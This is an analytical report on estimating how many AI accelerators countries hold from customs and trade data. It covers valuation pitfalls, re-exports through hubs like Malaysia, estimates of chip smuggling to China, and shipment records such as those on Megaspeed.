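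The stage of production matters even more for packaged GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the GPU in the GB200 systems, costs about $6,400 to make, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. If packaged GPUs enter Mexico at close to their production cost, $1 billion of imports represents about 156,000 of them. Dividing by a sale price of $35,000 instead would give fewer than 29,000.

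Sales between related firms can cause a smaller error. A contract manufacturer's Mexican plant may sell a rack to the manufacturer's American subsidiary, which imports it and resells it to the customer. US customs officials accept the price between the two firms if their relationship did not influence it. The importer can show this, for example, by comparing the price with those charged to unrelated buyers. Otherwise, officials use another basis, such as the value of identical goods or the cost of production plus a normal profit.

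Even a price that is acceptable to customs may be lower than the price the customer pays. If the subsidiary imports a rack at $2.8 million and resells it for $3 million, dividing the customs value by $3 million makes the count 7 percent too low. Under US rules, an importer can also sometimes declare the price from an earlier sale in the chain, which leaves out a middleman's profit.

### Price changes

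In June 2026, Beatrice Tsai of Taiwan's finance ministry said that higher prices for technology products had raised the value of exports, according to Focus Taiwan. In April, the Taipei Times reported that Taiwan's export price index was rising at its fastest pace in nearly four years because important materials and components cost more.

Memory prices were already rising in 2025. Taiwan News reported that manufacturers were prioritizing memory for high-end AI servers, which reduced the supply of cheaper kinds and raised their prices.

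By contrast, the US import price index for computers and related equipment was 100.0 in December 2025 and 100.2 in April 2026, according to *Import Price Index (NAICS)* (2026) from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

The two countries' figures measure different things. Tsai was explaining the value of exports, which rises when prices rise, when companies ship more, or when they switch to more expensive products. Taiwan's export price index covers exports in general, including memory and other components. The US index covers finished computers and equipment such as printers, but not chips sold separately.

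The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles its import price index by asking companies for the price of the same product each month. When a new model replaces an old one, the bureau tries to remove the part of the price difference that reflects better quality. The GB300 rack costs about 15 percent more than the GB200 rack by HSBC's estimates, but each of its GPUs has about 100 gigabytes more memory. The index might therefore record little or no inflation even if the average price of a rack rises by 15 percent.

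The estimated number of racks depends heavily on the price used. Suppose a country's imports of AI racks rise from $10 billion to $13 billion while the price of a rack rises from $3 million to $3.45 million. Dividing the $13 billion by the old price gives about 4,330 racks, while dividing it by the new price gives about 3,770.

| Method | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the price is still $3 million | 4,333 | 312,000 |
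| Use the current price of $3.45 million | 3,768 | 271,000 |

The first method overstates the number of GPUs by 15 percent. Adjusting the dollar total with an index that rose 0.2 percent would hardly reduce that error.

To count accelerators, it is better to divide the import value by a system's price in the month it was imported, without further adjusting for inflation. A quality-adjusted index is more suitable for estimating computing power, although a general computer index may be a poor match for AI racks. FRED's *Import Price Index by Origin (NAICS)* (2026) tracks computers and electronics from a group of Asian economies that includes Taiwan, so it is closer to the right set of suppliers but covers an even broader range of products.

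### An estimate for January 2026

US imports under 8471.50 were worth about $20.3 billion in January 2026, according to Base's *HTS 8471.50.01* (2026). That is plausible, since Hsiao's total for the first half of the year averages $23.9 billion a month. But Base attributes all of the imports to one country, which must be wrong. Base also gives no quantity, so the table below uses three assumed quantities, with ordinary servers at $10,000 and racks at $3 million.

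| Assumed number of items | Mean value | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $203,000 | 6,450 | 464,000 |
| 500,000 | $40,600 | 5,110 | 368,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $20,300 | 3,440 | 248,000 |

The true number of items could be high. Panjiva's older article counted 1.54 million imported "servers" in one month. At $10,000 each, they would have been worth $15.4 billion, five times the monthly average for all of 8471.50 in 2023, so many must have been much cheaper, perhaps small computers or motherboards. If the ordinary goods in January 2026 cost $2,000 on average, a million items would imply about 439,000 GPUs instead of 248,000.

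Without a quantity, an analyst could instead subtract the monthly value of imports from before most of the AI boom. Imports under 8471.50 averaged about $3.1 billion a month in 2023. Subtracting that from January's total leaves $17.2 billion, enough for about 413,000 GPUs at $3 million a rack or 310,000 at $4 million. This may remove too much, because the 2023 figure already included some AI servers, or too little, because higher memory prices may have made ordinary servers more expensive since then.

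If all of the $17.2 billion had gone to eight-GPU servers at $190,000 each, it would have bought about 724,000 GPUs. That scenario is much less likely, because Epoch AI found that the 72-GPU rack was by far the most popular form of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

These figures leave out accelerators that arrived as parts and do not subtract exports. Base's *HTS 8473.30.20.00*, a page for face plates and latches, shows $9.1 billion of imports in January 2026, but the site gives the same figure for another line, so it is probably the total for all of 8473.30. If half of that was accelerator boards worth $35,000 per GPU, it would add about 130,000 GPUs. That share is a guess, and the average value per item cannot confirm it because latches and boards share a code.

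## Re-exports and transshipment hubs

Import figures are a fair guide to how many accelerators are installed in a country that keeps most of what it buys. In a trading or assembly hub, much of the hardware leaves again, and some never enters the import figures. Malaysia is the most disputed case. In the first four months of 2025, Taiwan sent Malaysia $6.45 billion of goods that news reports called GPUs. In November 2026, Malaysian officials were still checking whether AI chips that had entered the country had since left.

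### What appears in a hub's statistics

Whether a server counts in the trade figures of a country it passes through depends mainly on its customs status there.

| What happens to the goods | In the hub's imports? | In the hub's exports? |
|---|---|---|
| A local data center installs them | Yes | No |
| A distributor imports them and sells them abroad unchanged | Yes | Yes, as re-exports |
| A factory imports boards and exports them inside servers | Yes | Yes, usually as domestic exports |
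| They wait in a free zone or customs warehouse, then leave | Yes under the general trade system, no under the strict special system | Same as for imports |
| They cross the country in transit, under customs control | No | No |
| A local company buys and resells them, but they travel directly between two other countries | No | No |

Transshipment, the movement of goods through a third place on the way to their destination, can fall in more than one of these rows. A server transferred between planes in customs transit adds nothing to the hub's totals, but one that a distributor imports and sells abroad a week later adds to both imports and exports.

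The exporter's records have a different weakness, because they give only the last destination known when the goods leave. Training material from SESRIC (2017), a statistics center for Islamic countries, describes this as the international norm. A Taiwanese exporter who knows that a server will go through Singapore to Malaysia should name Malaysia. If the server is then sold to a third country without the exporter's knowledge, the record will still show Malaysia. Taiwan's figures for Malaysia therefore measure where exporters believed the goods were going.

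### Retained imports

For an estimate of installed accelerators, the useful quantity is *retained imports*, the part of a country's imports that stays there:

retained imports = imports − re-exports − imported goods that leave inside assembled products

The last term matters because servers built domestically from imported boards may count as domestic exports, not re-exports. If only re-exports were subtracted, the estimate would still include those boards after they had left the country.

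Imports and re-exports also have to be valued at the same prices. Hong Kong, which re-exports most of what it imports, has long dealt with this problem. According to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA 2007), no official statistics measure retained imports directly. Statisticians survey traders to find the *re-export margin*, the difference between the import price and the re-export price as a percentage of the re-export price. They remove this margin from the value of re-exports before subtracting re-exports from imports.

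The correction can be large. The Hong Kong government's yearbook, *Hong Kong 2004*, gives imports of capital goods as HK$565.4 billion and re-exports as HK$536.7 billion. Subtracting re-exports from imports leaves HK$28.7 billion, but the official estimate of retained imports was HK$122.0 billion, more than four times as much. The difference implies an average margin of about 17 percent of the value of re-exports.

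The same thing would happen with AI hardware. Suppose a hub imports boards worth $1 billion, at $40,000 per accelerator. A distributor buys $200 million of these boards and re-exports them for $220 million, and a factory puts another $500 million of them into servers that it exports for $650 million. Subtracting both export values from imports leaves $130 million, or 3,250 accelerators. But the boards that stayed cost $300 million, so the hub kept 7,500 accelerators.

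### The Malaysian surge

The pseudonymous X account @kakashiii111 compiled the Malaysian figures from Taiwanese government data, and Nenni reposted them on an industry forum in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*.

| Period | Reported "GPU" shipments to Malaysia |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.82 billion |
| 2023 | $1.28 billion |
| 2024 | $4.88 billion |
| January 2025 | $1.12 billion |
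| February 2025 | $0.63 billion |
| March 2025 | $1.96 billion |
| April 2025 | $2.74 billion |

These shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia totaled $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, a third more than in all of 2024. The figures come from Taiwan's export data, although reports described the goods as Malaysian imports, and they do not subtract anything Malaysia exported.

The label "GPU" is also doubtful because the post included no customs code. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reproduces a related post that credits the same account and lists HS 84718, meaning 8471.80, the code for other computer units. That code is plausible because Taiwanese exporters declared much of their AI hardware for the United States under it in the same months.

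However, 8471.80 alone cannot account for the series if the other published figures are right. Tom's Hardware puts Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under all of heading 8471 at $1.87 billion in March 2025, which is less than the "GPU" figure of $1.96 billion for that month. Adding the $61 million of computer parts under heading 8473 brings the total to $1.93 billion, close to the "GPU" figure.

TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion for heading 8471 in March. Its figure for a year earlier also differs from the one in Tom's Hardware, so it probably mislabels April's data as March's. If so, the "GPU" figure exceeded the total for all computers in April as well, by about $340 million. The series therefore probably combines several codes for computers and parts, and perhaps some bare chips, so the accelerators in it could be worth well under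 $6.45 billion.

There is no sign of a public continuation of the series after April 2025. An analyst could extend it from Taiwan's trade database, but would first have to find a set of codes that reproduces the earlier months. Malaysia's published totals give only a rough idea of what happened next, because they cover all goods:

- In April 2025, total imports were 20 percent higher than a year earlier, according to DOSM, Malaysia's statistics department. Re-exports were up 46 percent, to 33.5 billion ringgit.
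- In August 2025, imports were 5.9 percent lower than a year earlier, while re-exports were up 22.6 percent, to 28.0 billion ringgit, according to DOSM (2025).
- In December 2025, imports from Taiwan were 1.1 billion ringgit higher than a year earlier, according to DOSM (2026).
- In February 2026, imports from Taiwan were up 36.4 percent, according to Trading Economics' *Malaysia Imports Rise More than Expected*.

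Imports from Taiwan were evidently still growing in early 2026, but these totals cannot show whether accelerators caused the growth.

### Four explanations

Malaysia was building many data centers at the time. The consulting firm DC Byte, cited by CEO Insights Asia, estimated that the country had more than two thirds of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia's five main growth markets. TrendForce reported that Microsoft planned to open its first Malaysian cloud region, with three data centers, by mid-2025.

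Some of the demand came from China. According to Fortune (2025), the Wall Street Journal found that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the finished models home. These accelerators stayed in Malaysia, so they belong in its installed stock regardless of who used them.

Some of the GPUs may also have gone to server assembly plants. The contract manufacturer Wiwynn began mass-producing racks in the Malaysian state of Johor in 2023 and added a motherboard line in 2024, according to TrendForce (2025). Supermicro's new plant in Johor began shipping in late 2024 and could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. At $40,000 per GPU, April's $2.74 billion would buy 68,500 GPUs, enough for about 950 racks of 72. That is less than a fifth of the plant's stated monthly capacity, though few of its racks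 may have been 72-GPU AI systems.

Malaysia's exports that month fit this explanation. According to DOSM, exports grew most to the United States (up 6.0 billion ringgit on a year earlier), Singapore (up 4.8 billion) and Mexico (up 2.5 billion). The United States was buying servers, and Mexico was buying parts to assemble into servers. China was not among the six countries with the largest increases. But the figures cover all goods, and an undeclared shipment to China would not appear in them.

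Buyers may also have been stockpiling ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation of January 2025 that would have required licenses for advanced chips in most of the world from May 15. The US government announced in May that it would drop the rule, and never enforced it. The fall in Malaysia's total imports by August is consistent with a rush to beat the deadline, though the threat of US tariffs could have had the same effect. In July, analysts at the research house MIDF thought another rush was plausible before a replacement rule, according to TechNode Global.

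Stockpiling explains the timing of the purchases but not where the chips went. A buyer who ordered early might have wanted them for a data center in Johor, an assembly line or a customer abroad.

The remaining explanation is onward shipment to China in breach of US export controls. In a letter to the commerce secretary, US Senator Cotton (2025) called Malaysia "a high-risk transshipment point for illegal chip diversion", but credited Malaysian officials with starting to act against it. Malaysian customs has since intercepted some shipments, including 72 servers worth about $13 million in an airport free zone in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The servers averaged $181,000 each, close to what large buyers paid for an eight-GPU H100 server in 2025.

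That shipment's papers described the servers as computer parts. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports on servers declared as electric components, which would normally fall outside the three main codes. Such cases prove that some diversion occurs but don't show how much. The $13 million shipment was worth about half a percent of the goods Taiwan reportedly sent to Malaysia in April 2025.

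Each explanation predicts something about the trade data.

| Explanation | Expected trade records | Where the accelerators end up |
|---|---|---|
| Local data centers | High imports, no matching exports | Malaysia |
| Server assembly | High imports, then higher exports of servers | Mostly abroad |
| Stockpiling | High imports, then a dip | Malaysia at first, then anywhere |
| Undeclared shipment to China | High imports, no matching exports | China |

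Detailed Malaysian export data can test for server assembly, and a longer series can test for stockpiling. But customs records look the same whether accelerators are installed locally or shipped out without a correct declaration. If 10,000 accelerators enter Malaysia and leave without a correct export declaration, retained imports still include all 10,000.

### Could Malaysian data centers have used them?

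Electricity supply is a separate check, because a data center can run only as many accelerators as it can power. At an assumed $40,000 each, $6.45 billion buys about 161,000 GPUs. If each GPU needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, together they need about 240 to 320 megawatts.

Malaysia's data centers had a capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts in November 2026, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The four months of shipments would take up 17 to 23 percent of that. Capacity must have been lower in spring 2025, since the industry grew quickly in between. If it was half as large, the shipments would have needed between a third and a half of the country's total data center capacity, some of which other customers already occupied.

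The answer also depends on how much of the trade was accelerators and how long it continued.

| Assumption | GPUs | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| $6.45 billion, all accelerators, $40,000 each | 161,000 | 240–320 MW |
| Same value, $30,000 each | 215,000 | 320–430 MW |
| Same value, half of it accelerators, $40,000 each | 81,000 | 120–160 MW |
| 2024 shipments added, all accelerators, $40,000 each | 283,000 | 425–570 MW |
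| April 2025 pace for 12 months, all accelerators, $40,000 each | 822,000 | 1,230–1,640 MW |

Malaysia could plausibly have eventually installed the chips it imported in early 2025, though many would probably have had to wait for new data centers. It could not have kept installing chips at April's import rate for long, because eighteen more months at that rate would have required another 1.8 to 2.5 gigawatts by the end of October 2026, more than the country's entire data center capacity. So either imports slowed, much of the hardware left the country, or a good part of it was not accelerators.

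The test can't show which of these happened. It also can't rule out diversion in early 2025, because spare data center capacity doesn't prove that the chips are there. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government had approved 117 data center projects, some of which were still under construction. Counting approved projects would therefore overstate how many accelerators Malaysia could run.

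Teoh reports that Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips, but since July 2025 has required a permit for US chips to leave. According to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, a law firm's summary, the controls cover transshipment and transit as well as exports. Permit records could therefore eventually include movements that trade statistics leave out, but only where someone applied for a permit, and they won't cover chips that left before July 2025.

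Malaysia's trade ministry announced on November 13, 2026 that it was checking with customs whether chips brought into the country had been re-exported. The review would also cover chips routed through Malaysia, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

### Singapore, Hong Kong and other hubs

Singapore complicates the Malaysian figures. TrendForce notes that Singaporean authorities investigated servers that had allegedly gone from Singapore to Malaysia, possibly for users in China. If Taiwan recorded these servers as exports to Singapore, its figures for exports to Malaysia would omit them. Nvidia also bills customers in Singapore for chips delivered elsewhere, and those chips may not appear in Singapore's customs records.

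Hong Kong is a separate customs territory from mainland China and publishes data on its re-exports, so analysts can see the trade that companies declare. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a shipment of advanced accelerators there would normally need a US license. Anyone without a license has a reason not to declare the goods accurately. Low recorded imports in Hong Kong are therefore weak evidence that few accelerators pass through.

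Thailand and Vietnam are easier to identify as suppliers of AI hardware than as users. Both sell the United States large amounts of computer equipment, though much of it is probably not AI servers. Vietnam also trades heavily with Malaysia, which imported 2.0 billion ringgit more from Vietnam in December 2025 than a year earlier. Adding up imports across the region could count the same parts several times.

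The United Arab Emirates mostly buys finished machines, so its imports under 8471.50 should be a better guide to its stock than Malaysia's imports are to Malaysia's. But many companies there operate in free zones, so analysts should check that the import series includes those zones. They should also compare the series with the exports to the UAE that Taiwan, Mexico and the United States report, and subtract any servers the UAE re-exports.

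New US rules will change the figures for several of these hubs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Malaysia's imports could fall after that date because buyers lack licenses or have moved their orders to another country, even if demand for computing has not changed.

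The rule also requires a license to supply data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market, so the rule could affect a large part of the country's accelerator stock. If a data center replaces its Chinese customers, the change will not appear in trade statistics, but any machines it sells abroad should appear as exports, possibly years after they arrived.

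### How many accelerators reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling, and it doesn't use national trade totals. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power.

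The researchers first used criminal indictments and investigative reporting to list cases in which chips had allegedly gone to China or disappeared. These cases involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the computing power. One is the US prosecution of Supermicro employees over $2.5 billion of servers. The other involves the cloud company Megaspeed, where reporters found a difference between the number of chips imported and the number counted in its data centers.

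The list includes unproven allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. It also omits undiscovered cases. Epoch AI therefore reduced the total for doubtful reports and raised it for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted computing power had been detected, with a median of 25 percent. For example, 100,000 detected accelerators would imply a true total of 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, but 1 million at 10 percent.

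A second calculation started with the market inside China. It multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for chips that did not pass through these sellers. The assumed ranges for 2024 were 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller.

| Method | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from legitimate supply | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
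| Resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI combined the methods by averaging random draws from the two distributions, which narrows the interval. This is reasonable if the errors are largely independent, but both methods use some of the same press investigations, so the combined interval may be too narrow.

Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk later put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are only partly independent, because Zakaria built on Grunewald and Fist's estimate and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on it.

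Trade totals cannot show how many chips are smuggled, partly because smuggling is small compared with the legal trade. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips. At $40,000 each, they would be worth $11.2 billion, about 6 percent of the $183.5 billion of computers that Taiwan exported that year. Ordinary discrepancies between two countries' records can be nearly as large. For example, US and Taiwanese records differed by $8.8 billion over the five months from December 2023.

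The totals also don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or elsewhere. Treating every accelerator with a Chinese user as smuggled would give a much higher figure, but it would include rentals that US rules generally allowed when Epoch AI made its estimate.

Trade data can set an upper limit on some claims about diversion. If Taiwan sent Malaysia about 161,000 GPUs in four months of early 2025, nobody could have diverted more than that from those shipments. But the limit is higher if the GPUs cost less than $40,000 each, and it excludes hardware that reached Malaysia through Singapore. It also rules out very little, because four months of one country's trade already gives a limit more than half as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all of 2025.

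## Shipment-level customs records

The individual shipment records behind Malaysia's monthly totals often show who bought the accelerators and which models arrived, details the totals can't show. In some countries, data companies collect and sell such records, and journalists have used them to follow one company's purchases shipment by shipment.

### What one record contains

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduced a Malaysian import record that the newspaper obtained through ImportGenius, a trade data company. The importer, Speedmatrix, is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company.

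| Field | Entry | In published statistics? |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June 27, 2024 | Month only |
| Importer | Speedmatrix, with an address near Kuala Lumpur | No |
| Exporter | Aivres Systems, San Jose, California | No |
| Product code | 8471809000 | Yes, at least to six digits |
| Description | A Kaytus model number, "H800 80G modules" and a storage drive | No |
| Country of origin | United States | Yes |
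| Route | By air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur | At most as a total |
| Value | $25,416,423 | Only as part of a total |

The description identifies the accelerator as Nvidia's H800, which no product code could do. The Times describes the goods as servers, but they entered under 8471.80, the code for other computer units, so an analyst who looked only at 8471.50 would have missed them.

The estimates of Malaysia's imports relied on Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, which would not include a shipment from Los Angeles.

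The record as printed gives no quantity. At the reported price of about $280,000 for a server with eight H800s, $25.4 million would buy about 91 servers, or roughly 730 GPUs. The description doesn't help much in checking this estimate because it lists one module, which could mean a single GPU or a board with eight.

### Which records are public

Trade databases mix customs declarations with *bills of lading*, which are carriers' receipts for cargo. A bill of lading normally names the shipper and recipient, briefly describes the goods, and gives the number of packages and their weight, but it need not give a price. A ship's *manifest* lists the cargo on board by bill of lading.

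The United States keeps import declarations confidential but releases data from ship manifests, which companies such as ImportGenius and Panjiva resell. Panjiva sued to obtain aircraft manifests as well, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the law does not require the government to release them. Truck and rail manifests are not public either. Importers can ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection to withhold their names from the ship data.

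These gaps make US manifests a poor source for counting accelerators. Much of the AI hardware from Taiwan arrives by air, and finished racks from Mexico arrive by truck. Someone searching the public manifests could find almost no records for a company that had imported thousands of GPUs.

Researchers have had more success with records from Asia. The Times used Malaysian import records, and Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian ones. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found exports of restricted Nvidia GPUs from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. These records can include air freight, as the Speedmatrix shipment shows. Comparable records that name the companies are generally not on sale for Taiwan, Singapore or Hong Kong, where much of the hardware is first shipped or changes hands.

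Access to shipment records can also change. In 2022, India made it an offense to publish the value, classification or quantity of individual traders' goods without legal authority, though Indian records continued to circulate.

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

In December 2025, Bloomberg published the most detailed comparison of trade records with an actual fleet. According to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data. The records showed that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025.

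Bloomberg compared the recorded imports with an inventory that Nvidia made during visits to Megaspeed's sites. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Bloomberg put the servers and racks in that inventory at the equivalent of "some 86,000 GPUs". That is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37 percent, fewer than the recorded imports.

The import value averages about $33,800 per GPU, which is plausible for a mix of eight-GPU servers and newer racks. At that average, the missing hardware would be worth about $1.7 billion.

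Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, cites a further Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025. Their value was about $44,900 each, or $3.2 million for the 72 in a full rack, which is close to the estimated price of a GB300 rack. But 17,544 chips would fill 243 racks with 48 GPUs left over, so some of the hardware may have arrived as separate trays, or the records may be incomplete.

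| Basis of the figure | Period | GPUs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian records, ImportGenius | June 2024–June 2025 | – | Nearly $2 billion |
| Malaysian and Indonesian records, Big Trade Data | 2023–November 2025 | At least 136,000 | At least $4.6 billion |
| Malaysian records reported by Bloomberg | November 2025 | At least 17,544 | About $787 million |
| Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites | 2025 | About 86,000 | – |

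The two totals from trade records are hard to reconcile. Without the November batch, Bloomberg's total is about $3.8 billion, almost twice what The Times found. Shipments to Indonesia may account for some of the difference. The Times may also have missed shipments that arrived under another company's name or were not in the ImportGenius data.

The reports also differ on timing. The Times found about $1 billion of purchases in three months of mid-2024 and roughly another billion over the next nine months. Cryptopolitan's summary of Bloomberg's report puts most of the purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule would have taken effect. If that is right, Megaspeed bought more than $2.3 billion of hardware in those weeks. Taiwan's reported "GPU" shipments to Malaysia in April 2025 were worth $2.74 billion. Stockpiling by a single company could therefore explain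 a good part of the surge, if its hardware came from Taiwan rather than California.

Megaspeed's accounts provide a rough check on the import values. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. This supports the claim that it acquired hardware worth billions. The Times' total looks low by comparison, although the assets may include more than GPUs. Megaspeed spent only $844,555 of cash on investment in 2024, so it probably obtained most of the equipment on credit.

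### What could explain the missing GPUs

A shortfall of 50,000 GPUs does not mean that 50,000 went to China, because some could have been in storage. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had inspected additional warehouses and that the hardware there had not gone to China. It would not say whether the number in storage matched the number missing. Nvidia also said it had identified "substantially" all of the products sent to Megaspeed.

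Some GPUs may have arrived after Nvidia's inspectors left. If the inventory predates the November 2025 batch, the 17,544 GPUs in that batch would account for about a third of the gap, leaving about 32,500 unexplained.

Nvidia's sales records may have been incomplete. Stanciuc describes the 50,000 as a shortfall in the number of chips that Nvidia told US officials its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. A shortfall in reported sales is different from one found through site visits, and it could result from poor record-keeping. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia sells most of its data center GPUs through distributors and other intermediaries, so Nvidia may not know every final buyer.

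Errors in the trade records could also have inflated the import count, but they would explain the whole gap only if more than a third of the recorded GPUs were duplicates or mistakes.

The trade records may also undercount imports. Cryptopolitan reports that more than half of the imported GPUs were Blackwells, but that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells at the data centers. If so, roughly 80,000 of the 86,000 GPUs in the inventory were older models, while the trade records show fewer than 68,000 older models entering the two countries. Either the records missed more than 10,000 GPUs, which would make the true shortfall larger than 50,000, or the "few thousand" refers to only some of the sites.

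Other evidence casts doubt on the inventory itself. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment.

Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion. Bloomberg did not find clear evidence of illegal transfers to China either, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025).

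Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, so the November batch needs a separate explanation. An import record gives the date goods arrived, not the date of sale, so a server maker could have been filling an earlier order. The batch might also have come from a reseller. The exporter's name and the invoice date would help distinguish these possibilities.

The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which means suppliers need a license to send them US goods. As of December 1, however, authorities had not established an export violation, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*.

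Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The inventory could resolve most of the uncertainty if it lists serial numbers and locations that can be checked against suppliers' delivery records. A total alone would not show whether the inspectors had counted the same machines that appear in the import records.

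### Dell servers from India to Russia

A server's model name can show how many accelerators it contains even when the customs record does not mention them. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian drug company, had exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August of that year. They were worth about $300 million and had come to India from Malaysia.

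Each XE9680 holds eight accelerators, so the shipments contained about 8,900. The average value was about $270,000 per server, or $33,800 per accelerator, which is reasonable for the equipment.

India's published export statistics for customs code 8471.50 would show only that it had sold Russia another $300 million of processing units. The same amount would also buy 30,000 ordinary servers at $10,000 each, with no accelerators.

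Dell sold the XE9680 server with different accelerators, including Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300X. An analyst who knows only the server model can count the chips but can't convert them precisely into H100-equivalents.

The records also helped to show that the servers did not stay in India. The exporter declared the goods unusually openly, perhaps because India had not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, so there was less reason to hide them from Indian customs. Smugglers who have a reason to hide goods may declare them falsely, as with the servers that Malaysian customs found declared as computer parts.

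Invoices can sometimes fill gaps in customs records. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes Chinese tax records for Sharetronic, a company that sells and rents AI servers. The records list 276 Super Micro servers of one model and 32 Dell servers that Sharetronic sold to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for a total of $92 million, or about $299,000 per server. If the Dell servers held eight GPUs each, as the Super Micro model does, there were 2,464 GPUs. The invoices do not identify the exact chips or their source, but they show that a Chinese company had the servers. An export record from another country would not show this if the exporter had declared a false destination.

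### Errors in shipment databases

Free-text descriptions make it difficult to find all the relevant records. The visible part of the Speedmatrix description includes "H800" but not "Nvidia", and it breaks off in the middle of a word. A search for "Nvidia" might therefore miss this $25 million shipment. Searching for "H800" would find it but miss any record that gave only the server's model number.

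Because of this limit, C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. It found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one eight-GPU server. At Megaspeed's average value per GPU, the total would be about 400 GPUs, a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

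Company names cause similar problems. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) names the seven companies added to the list, including Speedmatrix, Swiftdata, MSFusion and Apex Enterprise Solutions. A search for "Megaspeed" would find none of these four, even though Speedmatrix received the Malaysian shipments that The Times traced. Researchers need corporate registers to connect the names, and a new subsidiary can begin importing before anyone has made the connection.

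The registers can also help identify the seller. Most of the hardware The Times traced came from Aivres, which a corporate data firm identified as the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Legal experts told The Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it is a California company.

Some databases contain the same goods twice. A freight company that combines several customers' cargo may receive a *master* bill of lading for the whole load and issue a separate *house* bill to each customer. If a master bill covers 30 servers and three house bills cover 10 each, adding all four gives 60. The Speedmatrix record includes a house bill number, which would help detect such duplicates. Combining databases from several resellers can also duplicate shipments, and these duplicates may go unnoticed because each reseller may spell the company's name differently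 or round the value.

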